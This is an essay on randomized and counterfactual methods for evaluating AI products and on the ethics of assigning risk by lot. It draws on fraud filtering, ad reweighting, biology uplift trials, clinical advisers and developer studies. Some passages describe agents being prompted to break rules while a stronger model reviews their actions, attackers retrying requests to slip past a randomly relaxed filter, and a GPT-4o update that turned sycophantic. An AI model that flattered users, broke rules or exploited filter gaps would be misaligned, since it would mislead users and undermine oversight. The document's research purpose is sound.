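The probability of letting a payment through can vary from payment to payment. Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments the model is least sure about, and very few of those that are almost certainly fraud. But a payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being let through has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's figures for its model's accuracy over the previous 90 days jumped whenever one such payment entered or left that period.

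These records also have an advantage over an A/B test, which compares only the versions the company ran. Stripe can use the same few hundred payments to estimate how any other threshold, or any number of new models, would have performed.

### Search advertising at Bing

Manapat credits the idea to earlier work on advertising. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) examines how prominently Microsoft's search engine, Bing, should display ads. An ad appeared above the search results only if its score passed a minimum. For five weeks, on part of Bing's traffic, Microsoft multiplied that minimum by a new random number for each page. The number averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages.

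The researchers then used these 22 million pages to estimate what other minimums would have done. They gave each page the weight

wᵢ = (probability of its random number under the new setting) / (probability under the setting in use).

Stripe's weight of 1/pᵢ is a special case where the new setting would let every payment through, so the numerator is 1.

Microsoft could check the answer because it had also run some pages with the minimum lowered by about 18%. The number of ads, the clicks and the revenue on those pages closely matched the estimates. The randomization itself slightly increased the number of ads at the top of the page, but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

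The estimates became much less certain for minimums outside the range that Microsoft had tried. Bottou and colleagues left out the pages with extreme weights and calculated how much the omission could change the result. This separates uncertainty caused by a small sample from uncertainty caused by the omitted pages. The company can reduce the first by collecting more data, but more of the same data will hardly reduce the second, so the company has to randomize over a wider range.

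Microsoft drew a new number for each page, so no user or advertiser experienced a lasting change. The estimates therefore leave out slow reactions, such as users learning to ignore ads after seeing too many irrelevant ones. Like a switchback experiment, this method is unsuitable for studying dependence on a chatbot.

### The answer a chatbot didn't give

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from several likely candidates. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that this randomness makes every exchange a "micro experiment", an experiment on one person. To use it, a company has to record the reply, the outcome, another reply that the system could have shown but didn't, and how probable that other reply was relative to the one shown.

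Imagine a company that wants to know whether suggesting that lonely users call a friend shortens their late-night conversations. The system writes two replies to each of 100,000 messages and flips a coin to decide which one to show. With invented numbers, the share of people still chatting two hours later might look like this:

| Replies written | Conversations | Suggestion shown | No suggestion shown |
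|---|---|---|---|
| Both suggest a friend | 20,000 | 25% | – |
| Only one does | 20,000 | 12% | 15% |
| Neither does | 60,000 | – | 10% |

This chatbot makes the suggestion most consistently to the loneliest people, who would chat longest anyway. An analyst who looked only at the replies people saw would find that 20.7% of those who got the suggestion were still chatting, compared with 10.7% of everyone else. That difference would make the suggestion appear to keep people online.

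Athey and colleagues' method uses only the middle row, where the two replies differed and the system picked at random which one to show. In that row, the suggestion reduces the share of people still chatting by 3 percentage points. The company doesn't have to measure loneliness, because loneliness affected which two replies the system wrote but not which of them it showed. If the system had shown one reply 80% of the time, the company would weight that reply's outcomes by 1/0.8 and the other's by 1/0.2.

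The 3 points are the combined effect of the suggestion and whatever accompanies it in this chatbot's writing. Replies that mention a friend may also be shorter or less likely to end with a question, and the shortness may be what ends the conversation. The combined effect is the useful one for a company deciding whether to favor such replies, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the company added the same sentence to every reply.

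The result also applies only to messages that the chatbot might have answered with or without the suggestion. If the company always showed the reply with the suggestion when only one of the two replies had it, it would change what 10,000 people saw, and about 300 fewer would still be chatting. The records can't show what the suggestion would do for people who never get it from this chatbot.

### What the records cost

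Most chatbots write only one reply. The company can get a second by running the same prompt again, which doubles the cost of generating text for the exchanges it studies. It can do this for a sample of conversations, and later in batches, so no user has to wait.

Athey and colleagues suggest calculating the relative probability of the two replies from the token probabilities that some AI providers supply. But when the second reply is an independent draw from the same model, the two should count equally. Say a model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%. It will draw A and then B 9% of the time, and B and then A another 9%. So when the two replies differ, the user was equally likely to have seen either, and weighting them by 90 and 10 would distort the result. The relative probability matters when something other than chance determines which reply the user sees, such as a ranking system.

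Another approach is to estimate the feature's assignment probability by rerunning a prompt several times and counting how often the feature appears. Athey and colleagues would drop prompts for which the feature appears almost always or almost never, because these prompts have very large weights and allow almost no comparison between responses with and without the feature.

Any rerun has to use the same model version, settings and saved context as the original, and providers eventually retire old versions. Saving the full context of conversations about loneliness also creates a privacy risk, which a company could limit by sampling fewer conversations. As a simple check, Athey and colleagues propose testing whether, among prompts for which 30% of the reruns suggest a friend, about 30% of the real users received that suggestion.

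### Whole models and months of use

When replies are long, a company has almost no hope of judging a new model by reweighting the old model's replies, much as Microsoft reweighted its pages, because the weight of a reply is the product of the weights of all its tokens. Suppose two models are so similar that the mismatch on a single token increases the variance by only 5%. If the tokens behave independently, a reply of 200 tokens multiplies the variance by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A million recorded replies would then provide about as much information as 58 replies from the new model.

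*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tried this with 4,961 real prompts and five versions of a chatbot. Even with stabilized weights, reweighting the records identified the better of two versions only 47% of the time, no better than chance. One of the five was a copy of the version that produced the records, so its weights should all have been equal. But the token probabilities were so unreliable that its raw weights reduced the effective sample to 26% of its real size.

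Having each version write fresh replies worked far better. An automated grader, calibrated against a small number of more expensive ratings, picked the better version 94% of the time. But the expensive ratings came from another AI model, GPT-5, so the test measured the quality of the replies, not their effects on people.

To include people's reactions, a company can combine newly generated replies with a small randomized experiment. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers a service whose users choose their own model. The service's records alone can't separate a model's effect from the effect of who chooses it. The experiment assigns models at random and shows how people rate particular replies to particular requests. Rerunning saved requests shows which replies each model tends to write. Together these give the average rating each model would get, and the many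 ordinary records only make that estimate more precise.

This method works for single exchanges and for models included in the experiment. In a long conversation, a person's state of mind shapes what the model writes in ways that the saved request may not capture, and the method's assumptions fail. The method therefore can't be used to study delusions and dependence, which develop over many exchanges.

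The positivity condition is also a problem for studying the effects of months of use. If each of a chatbot's replies has a 50% chance of flattering the user, and she receives 300 replies in a month, the chance that all 300 flatter her is 1 in 2³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁰. So no one in the records has spent a month with a chatbot that always flatters, or with one that never does. The company could estimate the effect of such a month by adding up the effects of single replies, but only by assuming that the 300th reply has the same effect as the first. To measure the effect without that assumption, it has to assign people to different versions and keep them there, as in an A/B test with a holdout group.

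### Random checks on AI agents

*Knowing When to Intervene* turns a single run of an AI agent into many small experiments by randomly deciding at each eligible step whether to intervene. In two of the three benchmarks, a simulated shop's customer service and a simulated phone, intervening means having a stronger model review the agent's proposed action. In the third, a set of programming problems, it means adding a note that encourages the agent to break the rules, which shows when the agent is most easily persuaded to do so.

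The effects varied so much from step to step that an average over a broad category of actions could hide one kind of step where a review helped. A company with limited money for reviews could use such results to choose which steps to review, although the experiments used fairly small models on simulated tasks.

The same runs can also help evaluate a fixed rule, such as reviewing every order cancellation and nothing else. But as runs get longer, few will happen to follow any particular rule exactly. With 20 eligible steps, for example, only about one run in a million will contain no reviews at all. The paper therefore estimates each rule's effect using a statistical model of how reviews at different steps affect the outcome. For nine rules in the simulated shop, the experimenters also ran each rule directly, and the results agreed with the estimates within the margin of error.

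### Relaxing a safeguard at random

Stripe could afford to let some suspicious payments through because the possible loss on each one is limited. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for this. An AI company could similarly let some responses past a filter that wrongly blocks crude jokes or ordinary medical questions, if doing so is also fair to the people affected. It should not do this with a filter that blocks instructions for making biological weapons, since a single released answer could do more harm than the experiment could prevent.

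The company can set the probability of release to zero for the most dangerous requests, but then it won't learn what releasing them would have done. If Stripe never released the 1,000 payments with the highest scores, it would know only that between 0 and 1,000 of them were legitimate, and would have to add that range to its estimate for the other 9,000.

AI companies can often do better than that by having experts read a random sample of the blocked requests. The experts can often tell from the text whether the filter made a mistake, which is much harder with a card payment, and nobody has to receive a dangerous answer. They can't tell what the person would have done with the answer, but it is reasonable to leave that unknown when the risk is severe.

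Attackers who know that a filter sometimes lets requests through can also keep retrying until one succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give a 90% chance. Manapat notes that fraudsters already retry declined cards, which also distorts the statistics because the attempts aren't independent. His solution is to make one random decision for each payment session and apply it to every attempt in that session.

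An AI company could go further and make one decision per account, so that repeating or rewording a request would never help. But an attacker with 45 accounts would again have a 90% chance that at least one was let through. Making one decision per verified business customer would be much harder to exploit, but the company would learn little about how the filter affects everyone else.

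## What have randomized studies of AI use found, and what got in their way?

Randomized studies of AI use have often found smaller effects than people expected, though some of the studies were too small to rule out important effects. They are also becoming harder to run, because a careful trial takes months, companies release new models before it ends, and many people now refuse to join a group that has to work without AI. A company that randomized its own releases would avoid some of these problems, mainly because people waiting for the new version would keep the one they already had.

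### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, one OpenAI model answered troubleshooting questions about virology better than 94% of the experts who took the same test, according to METR. That didn't show whether the model could help an untrained person do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

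Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so chance could have hidden a large effect. Within the margin of error, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial can't rule out that AI raised success from 6.6% to 17%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

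The intermediate results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are not independent evidence, because someone who falls behind early tends to stay behind. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis only after so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

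The trial measured what people could do with the models, so its result depends on both the people and the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a chatbot to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The result describes the models and users of mid-2025. Models have since improved a great deal, and people have had more practice with them.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

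The closest study on harm to ordinary users is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, voice chat with a neutral ChatGPT voice or voice chat with a more emotionally engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

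The differences between the groups were tiny. Fang and colleagues estimated no average difference larger than 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

These estimates compare people who spent the same amount of time chatting, which is a weakness because the assigned version changed how long people chatted, from 4.4 minutes a day for typing to 6.2 for the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was keener than most people assigned to type, but six minutes was about average for the engaging voice. Comparing two such people can bring back some of the confounding that random assignment removed. A company deciding whether to release a voice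 should compare the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, because that difference includes any harm from talking longer.

People who chatted longer also ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations. Nobody averaged more than 28 minutes a day, so the study has no data on people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

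In Fang and colleagues' four-week study, participants overall became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. Everyone had a chatbot, so these changes may have had other causes, and Fang and colleagues suggest holidays or the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids this problem by assigning some people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others to an activity without AI. It mentions an earlier study that told its control group to use AI and the internet as usual, which measures only what the chatbot adds to the AI people already use. A company updating a chatbot doesn't need a chatbot-free group, but someone deciding whether children should have companion chatbots at all does.

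### Advice to clinicians and judges

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran a trial very similar to a randomized rollout of a safeguard. In January 2025 it gave an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked a clinician's notes during each visit and showed a red warning if it found a serious problem. It also ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could count the warnings they would have seen.

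*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff with a county official, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the AI adviser. Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the adviser. They found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the adviser said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance.

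During the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the effect grew. A one-month trial would have found almost no benefit from the adviser, and a clinic that switched it on without the coaching might not get the full benefit.

A second trial of almost the same tool began in April 2025 in 16 Penda clinics and focused on patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, but chance could not be ruled out,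 since the plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The adjustment mattered because Agweyu and colleagues had randomized clinicians, who saw very different numbers of patients. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others.

As in the first study, reviewers gave higher ratings to the records of clinicians who had the adviser. Those ratings measure patients' health only indirectly, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than it improves anyone's health. The second trial was also too small to show whether the adviser affected hospitalizations or deaths. It recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients. The organizers decided not to extend the trial.

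Judges are harder to assess than clinicians, because a court often can't find out whether a decision was right. In the Dane County trial, a judge decided whether to release each defendant without payment or require cash bail, and saw a risk score in a random half of cases. If the judge required bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done without it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that the trial can still measure whether the score changed the number of mistakes. In an invented example, the judge without the score releases 70 of 100 defendants without bail, of whom 14 commit a new crime and 56 don't. The judge with the score releases 66 of another 100, of whom 12 commit a new crime and 54 don't. The score therefore prevents two wrong releases. Because of random assignment, both groups contain about the same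 number of people who would commit no crime if released. If the judge with the score releases two fewer of them, two more must have had to post bail unnecessarily. We can tell that the total number of mistakes hasn't changed without knowing what that total is.

The judge agreed with the score's recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing the score, but made mistakes at the same rate. Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have required bail from more people who would not have committed a crime.

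An AI company could compare two filters in the same way, by assigning requests to them at random and counting the harmful and harmless replies each one let through. Unlike Stripe's method, this wouldn't require releasing anything a filter had blocked. But it would show only which filter made fewer mistakes in total, and it would fail if people changed their requests in response to the filter.

### The same product in different places

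A trial in one place may be weak evidence about the effects of a worldwide release. Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, which probably left the adviser less to improve. They add that the adviser might help more in clinics with fewer resources.

The effect of an AI tool can even change direction from one setting to another. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI tutor raises test scores by 5 points in schools where teachers lead the lessons and lowers them by 5 points in schools where students use it alone to finish their homework. A trial in only the first kind of school would make the tutor look helpful everywhere, and a trial with equal numbers of students from each kind of school would find no effect on average.

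A company releasing one product everywhere could check for such differences by randomizing access within each country, measuring the same outcome in each, and comparing the effects. If it tested only in the country where its engineers live, it might release a product that does harm elsewhere.

### Slow trials and fast releases

METR estimates that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, but the biology trial ran for eight weeks and took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading written tests of AI's biological knowledge ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). METR therefore sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. For periods when decision makers need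 constant evidence, METR suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out.

Four new leading models were released while the biology trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as they came out in August, near the end of the eight weeks. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group stayed fair. But the trial measured the effect of a changing mixture of models, so we can't tell from it what effect any one of them would have had.

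Companies also change models without announcing it. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One was planning a cybersecurity study when a model began refusing more requests, although its name had not changed, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches only some participants, researchers unknowingly compare people who used different versions of the model.

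Results can also arrive after the decision they should inform. The Dane County trial lasted two and a half years. According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the court would provide the scores in every eligible case from January 3, 2020, leaving no comparison group. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is dated four years later.

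Another obstacle is that people in the control group may use AI anyway. In the biology trial, firewalls blocked chatbots on the laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI to help with the study. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. At Penda, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians the adviser, which affected 45 visits. These problems were minor because the researchers controlled the equipment, which they couldn't do in most workplaces and homes. If half of a control group uses AI as much as the treatment group, the measured effect shrinks by half.

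### Developers who would not work without AI

In METR's studies of software developers, some people objected to being in the control group. In the first study, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported.

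AI tools then improved quickly, and in August 2025 METR began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR doesn't trust either figure, because developers who expected a lot from AI declined to take part and many participants held tasks back. One developer explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because such a task might take him 20 hours if he were randomly assigned to do it without AI.

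Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on 60 of the tasks and eight hours on the other 40. Over all 100, it reduces the average time to

(60 × 9 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 6.2 hours,

a saving of 38%. If she holds back 30 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average with AI for the 70 she submits is

(60 × 9 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 8 hours,

a saving of 20%. The study would measure the 20% correctly, since she chose her tasks before the random assignment. But anyone who applied that figure to all her work would underestimate AI by almost half.

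Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one completed none of those tasks. This distorts the comparison even for the tasks they had submitted. Suppose AI makes no difference to how long tasks take, half of all tasks take 4 hours and the rest take 16, and developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI. The tasks they finish will average 10 hours with AI and 8 hours without it, so AI will appear to make tasks take 25% longer.

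Another problem was that the developers who used AI most heavily often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the time saved was no longer a good measure of what AI was worth to them.

METR is considering several new designs. More people might take part and follow the rules if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would no longer come from their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The choice of tasks would then matter less, but even more developers would probably refuse, and the study would have less statistical power. Surveys and records of ordinary work don't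 need a control group, but they aren't randomized.

METR's study probably underestimated how useful AI was because of the people missing from it, and a safety trial could underestimate harm for the same reason. Many of the people who depend most on a companion chatbot would probably refuse to give it up for a month. A trial that required this could find no harm because the people most at risk never joined.

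The strongest argument for randomizing early is that nobody has come to rely on a new version before its release. A company can then randomize access among everyone eligible, including the people who will later become most attached to it. A few months after a general release, many of those people would refuse to give it up. METR had a usable control group in the first half of 2025 but had lost it by the end of the year.

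For many existing uses of AI, it is too late to run a comparison with no AI. Researchers can still compare each new version with the last by randomizing its rollout, and they can measure the combined effect of several updates with a holdout group.

### What a company could fix by randomizing

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had mostly run small studies, with a median sample of 110 people. Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000. A study of 110 people can show whether AI helps people with a difficult task, but it is far too small to detect a harm that affects one user in 1,000. A company that randomized a release could study hundreds of thousands of its own users without recruiting anyone.

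The company also controls the product, so it can keep model versions fixed for the length of a study, which an outside researcher has to ask for. The practitioners want AI companies to guarantee fixed versions and to label every version clearly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise tells researchers to fix the version. The company should still record any repairs it makes to either version during the test.

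A rollout would also fit the release schedule better, because the test would run during the release instead of in the few days before it. But some people would use the new version before anyone knew the result, so a rollout suits only releases that the company can reverse.

One university researcher considers phased releases an underused source of evidence and says "it's not that expensive", since companies often can't serve everyone at once anyway. Paskov and colleagues add that even without a lottery, a release can resemble an experiment if server capacity, geography or subscription tier decides who gets access first. That may be true of server capacity, but it is much less convincing for subscription tiers, because they attract different kinds of user.

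Several obstacles would remain. A company can keep its new version away from the control group, but it can't stop them from using a rival's. The practitioners monitor their control groups, and some propose letting participants admit at the end of a study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. A company could similarly survey both groups about their use of rivals' AI. Where colleagues or classmates share what AI gives them, the company would also have to assign whole groups rather than individuals, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises.

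Even a company that owns the product has to wait for slow harms such as dependence to appear. Some of the most important outcomes also occur outside the product. Penda's follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of its patients, and a chatbot company would probably have even more trouble reaching people who stopped using the chatbot because they were unwell.

*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state exactly which people, AI system, alternative and period a result covers, and to treat anything beyond that as unproven. Companies should adopt this rule for their own tests. They should be more careful with its recommendation to require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. That threshold is sensible for announcing a benefit, but a company that used it to decide when to raise an alarm about harm would either miss more real harms or need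 about 1.7 times as many people to detect the same effect.

A rollout also can't replace a trial like the one in the biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues could switch off the safety filters because they had chosen the participants, supplied the materials and kept everyone in one building. A company can't switch off the filters for the public, so even a very large release wouldn't show how much the unfiltered model could help someone who wanted to make a virus. Small supervised trials will remain necessary to answer that question, and companies should run them before the release.

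## Is it fair to assign risk by lot?

A company can fairly let chance decide who gets which version if giving either version to everyone would be acceptable, if experts disagree about which is safer, and if the company will act on what it learns. It shouldn't use a lottery to withhold a protection that experts agree works, or to expose people to something it would otherwise never have released. A company's obligations to people included in the experiment without choosing to be, some of whom have never used its product, are harder to determine.

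### The argument for randomizing

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer is the best-known defender of such experiments. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), she explains an argument she made with the psychologist Christopher Chabris. They imagine an employer who wants her staff to save more for retirement and suspects that telling them how much colleagues their age are saving would help. It would be acceptable to send this information to everyone or to nobody. If she sends it to a random half of her staff, she will find out whether it works, but people may object that she is experimenting on them. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion". In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she argues that companies should test their products continually, because regulators can't feasibly demand evidence of safety in advance for most innovations.

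Applied to the release of an AI model, the argument runs like this:

- The company could acceptably give everyone version A, and it could acceptably give everyone version B.
- People will get one or the other whether or not the company runs an experiment.
- Nobody knows which version is safer.
- Choosing by chance therefore adds no expected risk for any person.
- It does add knowledge, which the company will use.
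- So randomizing is at least as acceptable as giving either version to everyone.

*Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a talk by Meyer, adds that the temporary inequality must be acceptable and that the choice must not depend on personal preference. If some users want a warm companion voice despite the risk of growing attached to it, and others don't, the company should let them choose.

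Meyer has support from Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics. According to Meyer, Beauchamp thinks the sharp line between research and ordinary practice has led to too much protection for research subjects and too little for patients, who may get untested treatments outside any study.

The claim about expected risk is true only if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the earlier example, version A causes 3 harms per 100,000 users and B causes either 2 or 4. If both are equally likely, B's expected rate is also 3, and a coin toss adds no expected risk. But if the company is 70% sure that B is worse, B's expected rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, and a coin toss gives a user an expected rate of 3.2. That is worse for her than if everyone got A, though better than if everyone got B. A weaker version of the argument still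 holds, because if giving her B for certain would be acceptable, giving her a 50% chance of B can hardly be too risky.

The condition also has to hold for each group the company can identify. If B looks no worse on average but the company knows it is dangerous for people with a history of psychosis, the company should keep them off B as far as it can.

### What counts as not knowing

Equipoise is real uncertainty, among people competent to judge, about which of two options is better. Medical ethicists once required the individual researcher to be uncertain. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, points out that few trials could meet this requirement, since a doctor who plans a trial usually leans towards the new treatment already. He requires disagreement within the expert community instead. A doctor with a strong preference may still take part if colleagues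 she considers competent prefer the other treatment. The trial must also be able to settle the disagreement.

By this standard, a hunch among the staff doesn't rule out an experiment. Some testers thought that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, which was a reason to investigate but didn't show that the update was harmful. However, if the *New York Times* is right that managers overrode a clear warning about sycophancy to increase engagement, the managers and those who warned them weren't disagreeing about which version was safer.

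*Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) proposes that each option in a trial should have the support of at least a "reasonable minority" of informed and conscientious experts. It doesn't say how large that minority must be. The idea is harder to apply to AI than to medicine, because many independent doctors can study the evidence on a drug, while the only people who know an unreleased model well may work for the company that wants to sell it. The company could show its evidence to outside experts, ask which version they would choose, and record their answers before the test begins.

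Disagreement alone doesn't justify a trial. If experts have good evidence that two versions are about equally safe, a trial would teach them little. If hardly anyone has studied the new version, laboratory tests may teach experts more than a trial would, while exposing fewer people. London and colleagues think a trial is best run when a few experts have become convinced of the new option and most still prefer the old one. If it is run later, supporters of the new option may be too committed to change their minds. In 1970 a trial found that tolbutamide, a widely used diabetes drug, was ineffective and possibly harmful, and many doctors rejected the result. A company that had built its business on a companion chatbot might be just as hard to convince.

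Freedman's requirement that a trial be able to settle the question rules out many small tests. If a test has too few people to detect the harm it is meant to find, the company puts them at risk without learning the answer. Wilder and Zhou argue that because field experiments affect participants directly, researchers owe them a well-designed study. They recommend starting with a small pilot to catch unexpected failures, then publicly registering the plan for the main trial before collecting any data.

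### Would people get it anyway?

Assigning B by lot is easiest to defend when a company is about to give it to everyone. If the company makes a random half wait, everyone who gets B would have got it anyway. This defense fails if people are exposed only because of the experiment. Suppose a company wants to know how lonely people react when a chatbot suddenly turns cold, but would never sell such a chatbot. People would not have encountered it otherwise, so the company should recruit volunteers and get their consent, as a psychologist would.

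A company can also make exposing people to B look inevitable. If it announces that everyone will get B on Monday, giving B to only half of them seems cautious, even if the company could have spent another month looking for faults. Meyer accepts that her argument takes the company's power to make such choices for granted, and that sometimes we shouldn't allow companies that power. Her example is Facebook adjusting its news feed to swing an election, which would be wrong with or without an experiment and should be stopped. Likewise, testing two versions of a chatbot that pressures lonely people into paying for affection doesn't justify offering it.

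The law professor Ryan Calo objected to Meyer and Chabris that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers. Meyer replied that their argument covers low-risk experiments that measure how a practice affects the people subject to it, not tests like those. It allows a company to go without consent only when asking would spoil the result, not when asking would merely be inconvenient.

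She also expects the company to respond to what it finds. It need not always change the product, but if it tested people without their consent, at some added risk to them, and learned something important, it may owe them the results. If it hides the results, those people bore the added risk for nothing. A company can make this less likely by committing in writing before the test, for example, to withdraw B if B raises hospital admissions by a stated amount.

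### Consent

To give informed consent, a person has to understand what will happen and the risks, and be free to refuse. Accepting a company's terms of service doesn't meet this standard, because few people read the terms, and those who do won't learn which experiments the company will run next year.

Meyer replies that nobody can consent to the unknown effects of an ordinary release either. That is true, but a company planning an experiment could tell people that it is comparing two versions and which harms it is watching for. It may have to withhold some details. For example, if employees knew that their colleagues were getting a different letter about retirement savings, they might change how much they saved. But a company can usually announce a test without telling each person which version they have.

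The company could also let people opt out. If they do so before the company assigns versions, the two groups remain comparable, although the result applies only to the kind of people who stayed in. If people leave after trying B, the company should still count them in the B group. Someone who opts out should be able to keep the old version until the test is over. Giving her B anyway and deleting her data would protect her privacy but still expose her to any risks B carries.

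Telling people afterwards is useful, though it doesn't replace asking them first. If B gave bad advice about medicines, the people who used B need to know so that they can check what they are taking. Meyer supports telling people, but she reports that some executives refuse to because they fear their employees' anger, and that the experiment then doesn't take place.

Minors and people in crisis often can't give informed consent. A parent could consent for a teenager, but the teenager may be using the chatbot to discuss things she hides from her parents. But excluding these groups from every test would leave them using products tested only on other people. Meyer notes that women and people with AIDS have demanded to be included in medical research for its benefits. A company could include vulnerable people in a test if both versions keep every protection known to work, the results will help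 people like them, and outsiders have approved the plan.

Meyer wants people with less at stake than the researchers to review any experiment that goes ahead without consent. She thinks a review board should include people from outside the company and people who aren't scientists. But she warns that review boards rarely check whether researchers follow the approved plan and sometimes block valuable studies.

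None of this helps a person who loses her savings to a fraudster using a more capable chatbot. She may never have used the product, and the fraudster cannot consent to the risk on her behalf.

### Every release as an experiment

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, offers a way to think about risks that spread beyond users. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to know its benefits and risks. Introducing one is a social experiment, even if nobody planned it as one. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. We can still change a technology while it is new, but we don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time we know, we may depend on it too much to change it. The developers who refused to work without AI in METR's second study show how quickly such dependence can develop.

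Van de Poel doesn't think individual consent can govern collective risks, because every affected person would then have a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. He proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with protections that stop a majority from sacrificing a few people. His sixteen conditions, which he derives from medical ethics, come under four principles:

| Principle | Conditions |
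|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the effects while respecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people involved; get democratic approval; give those people influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
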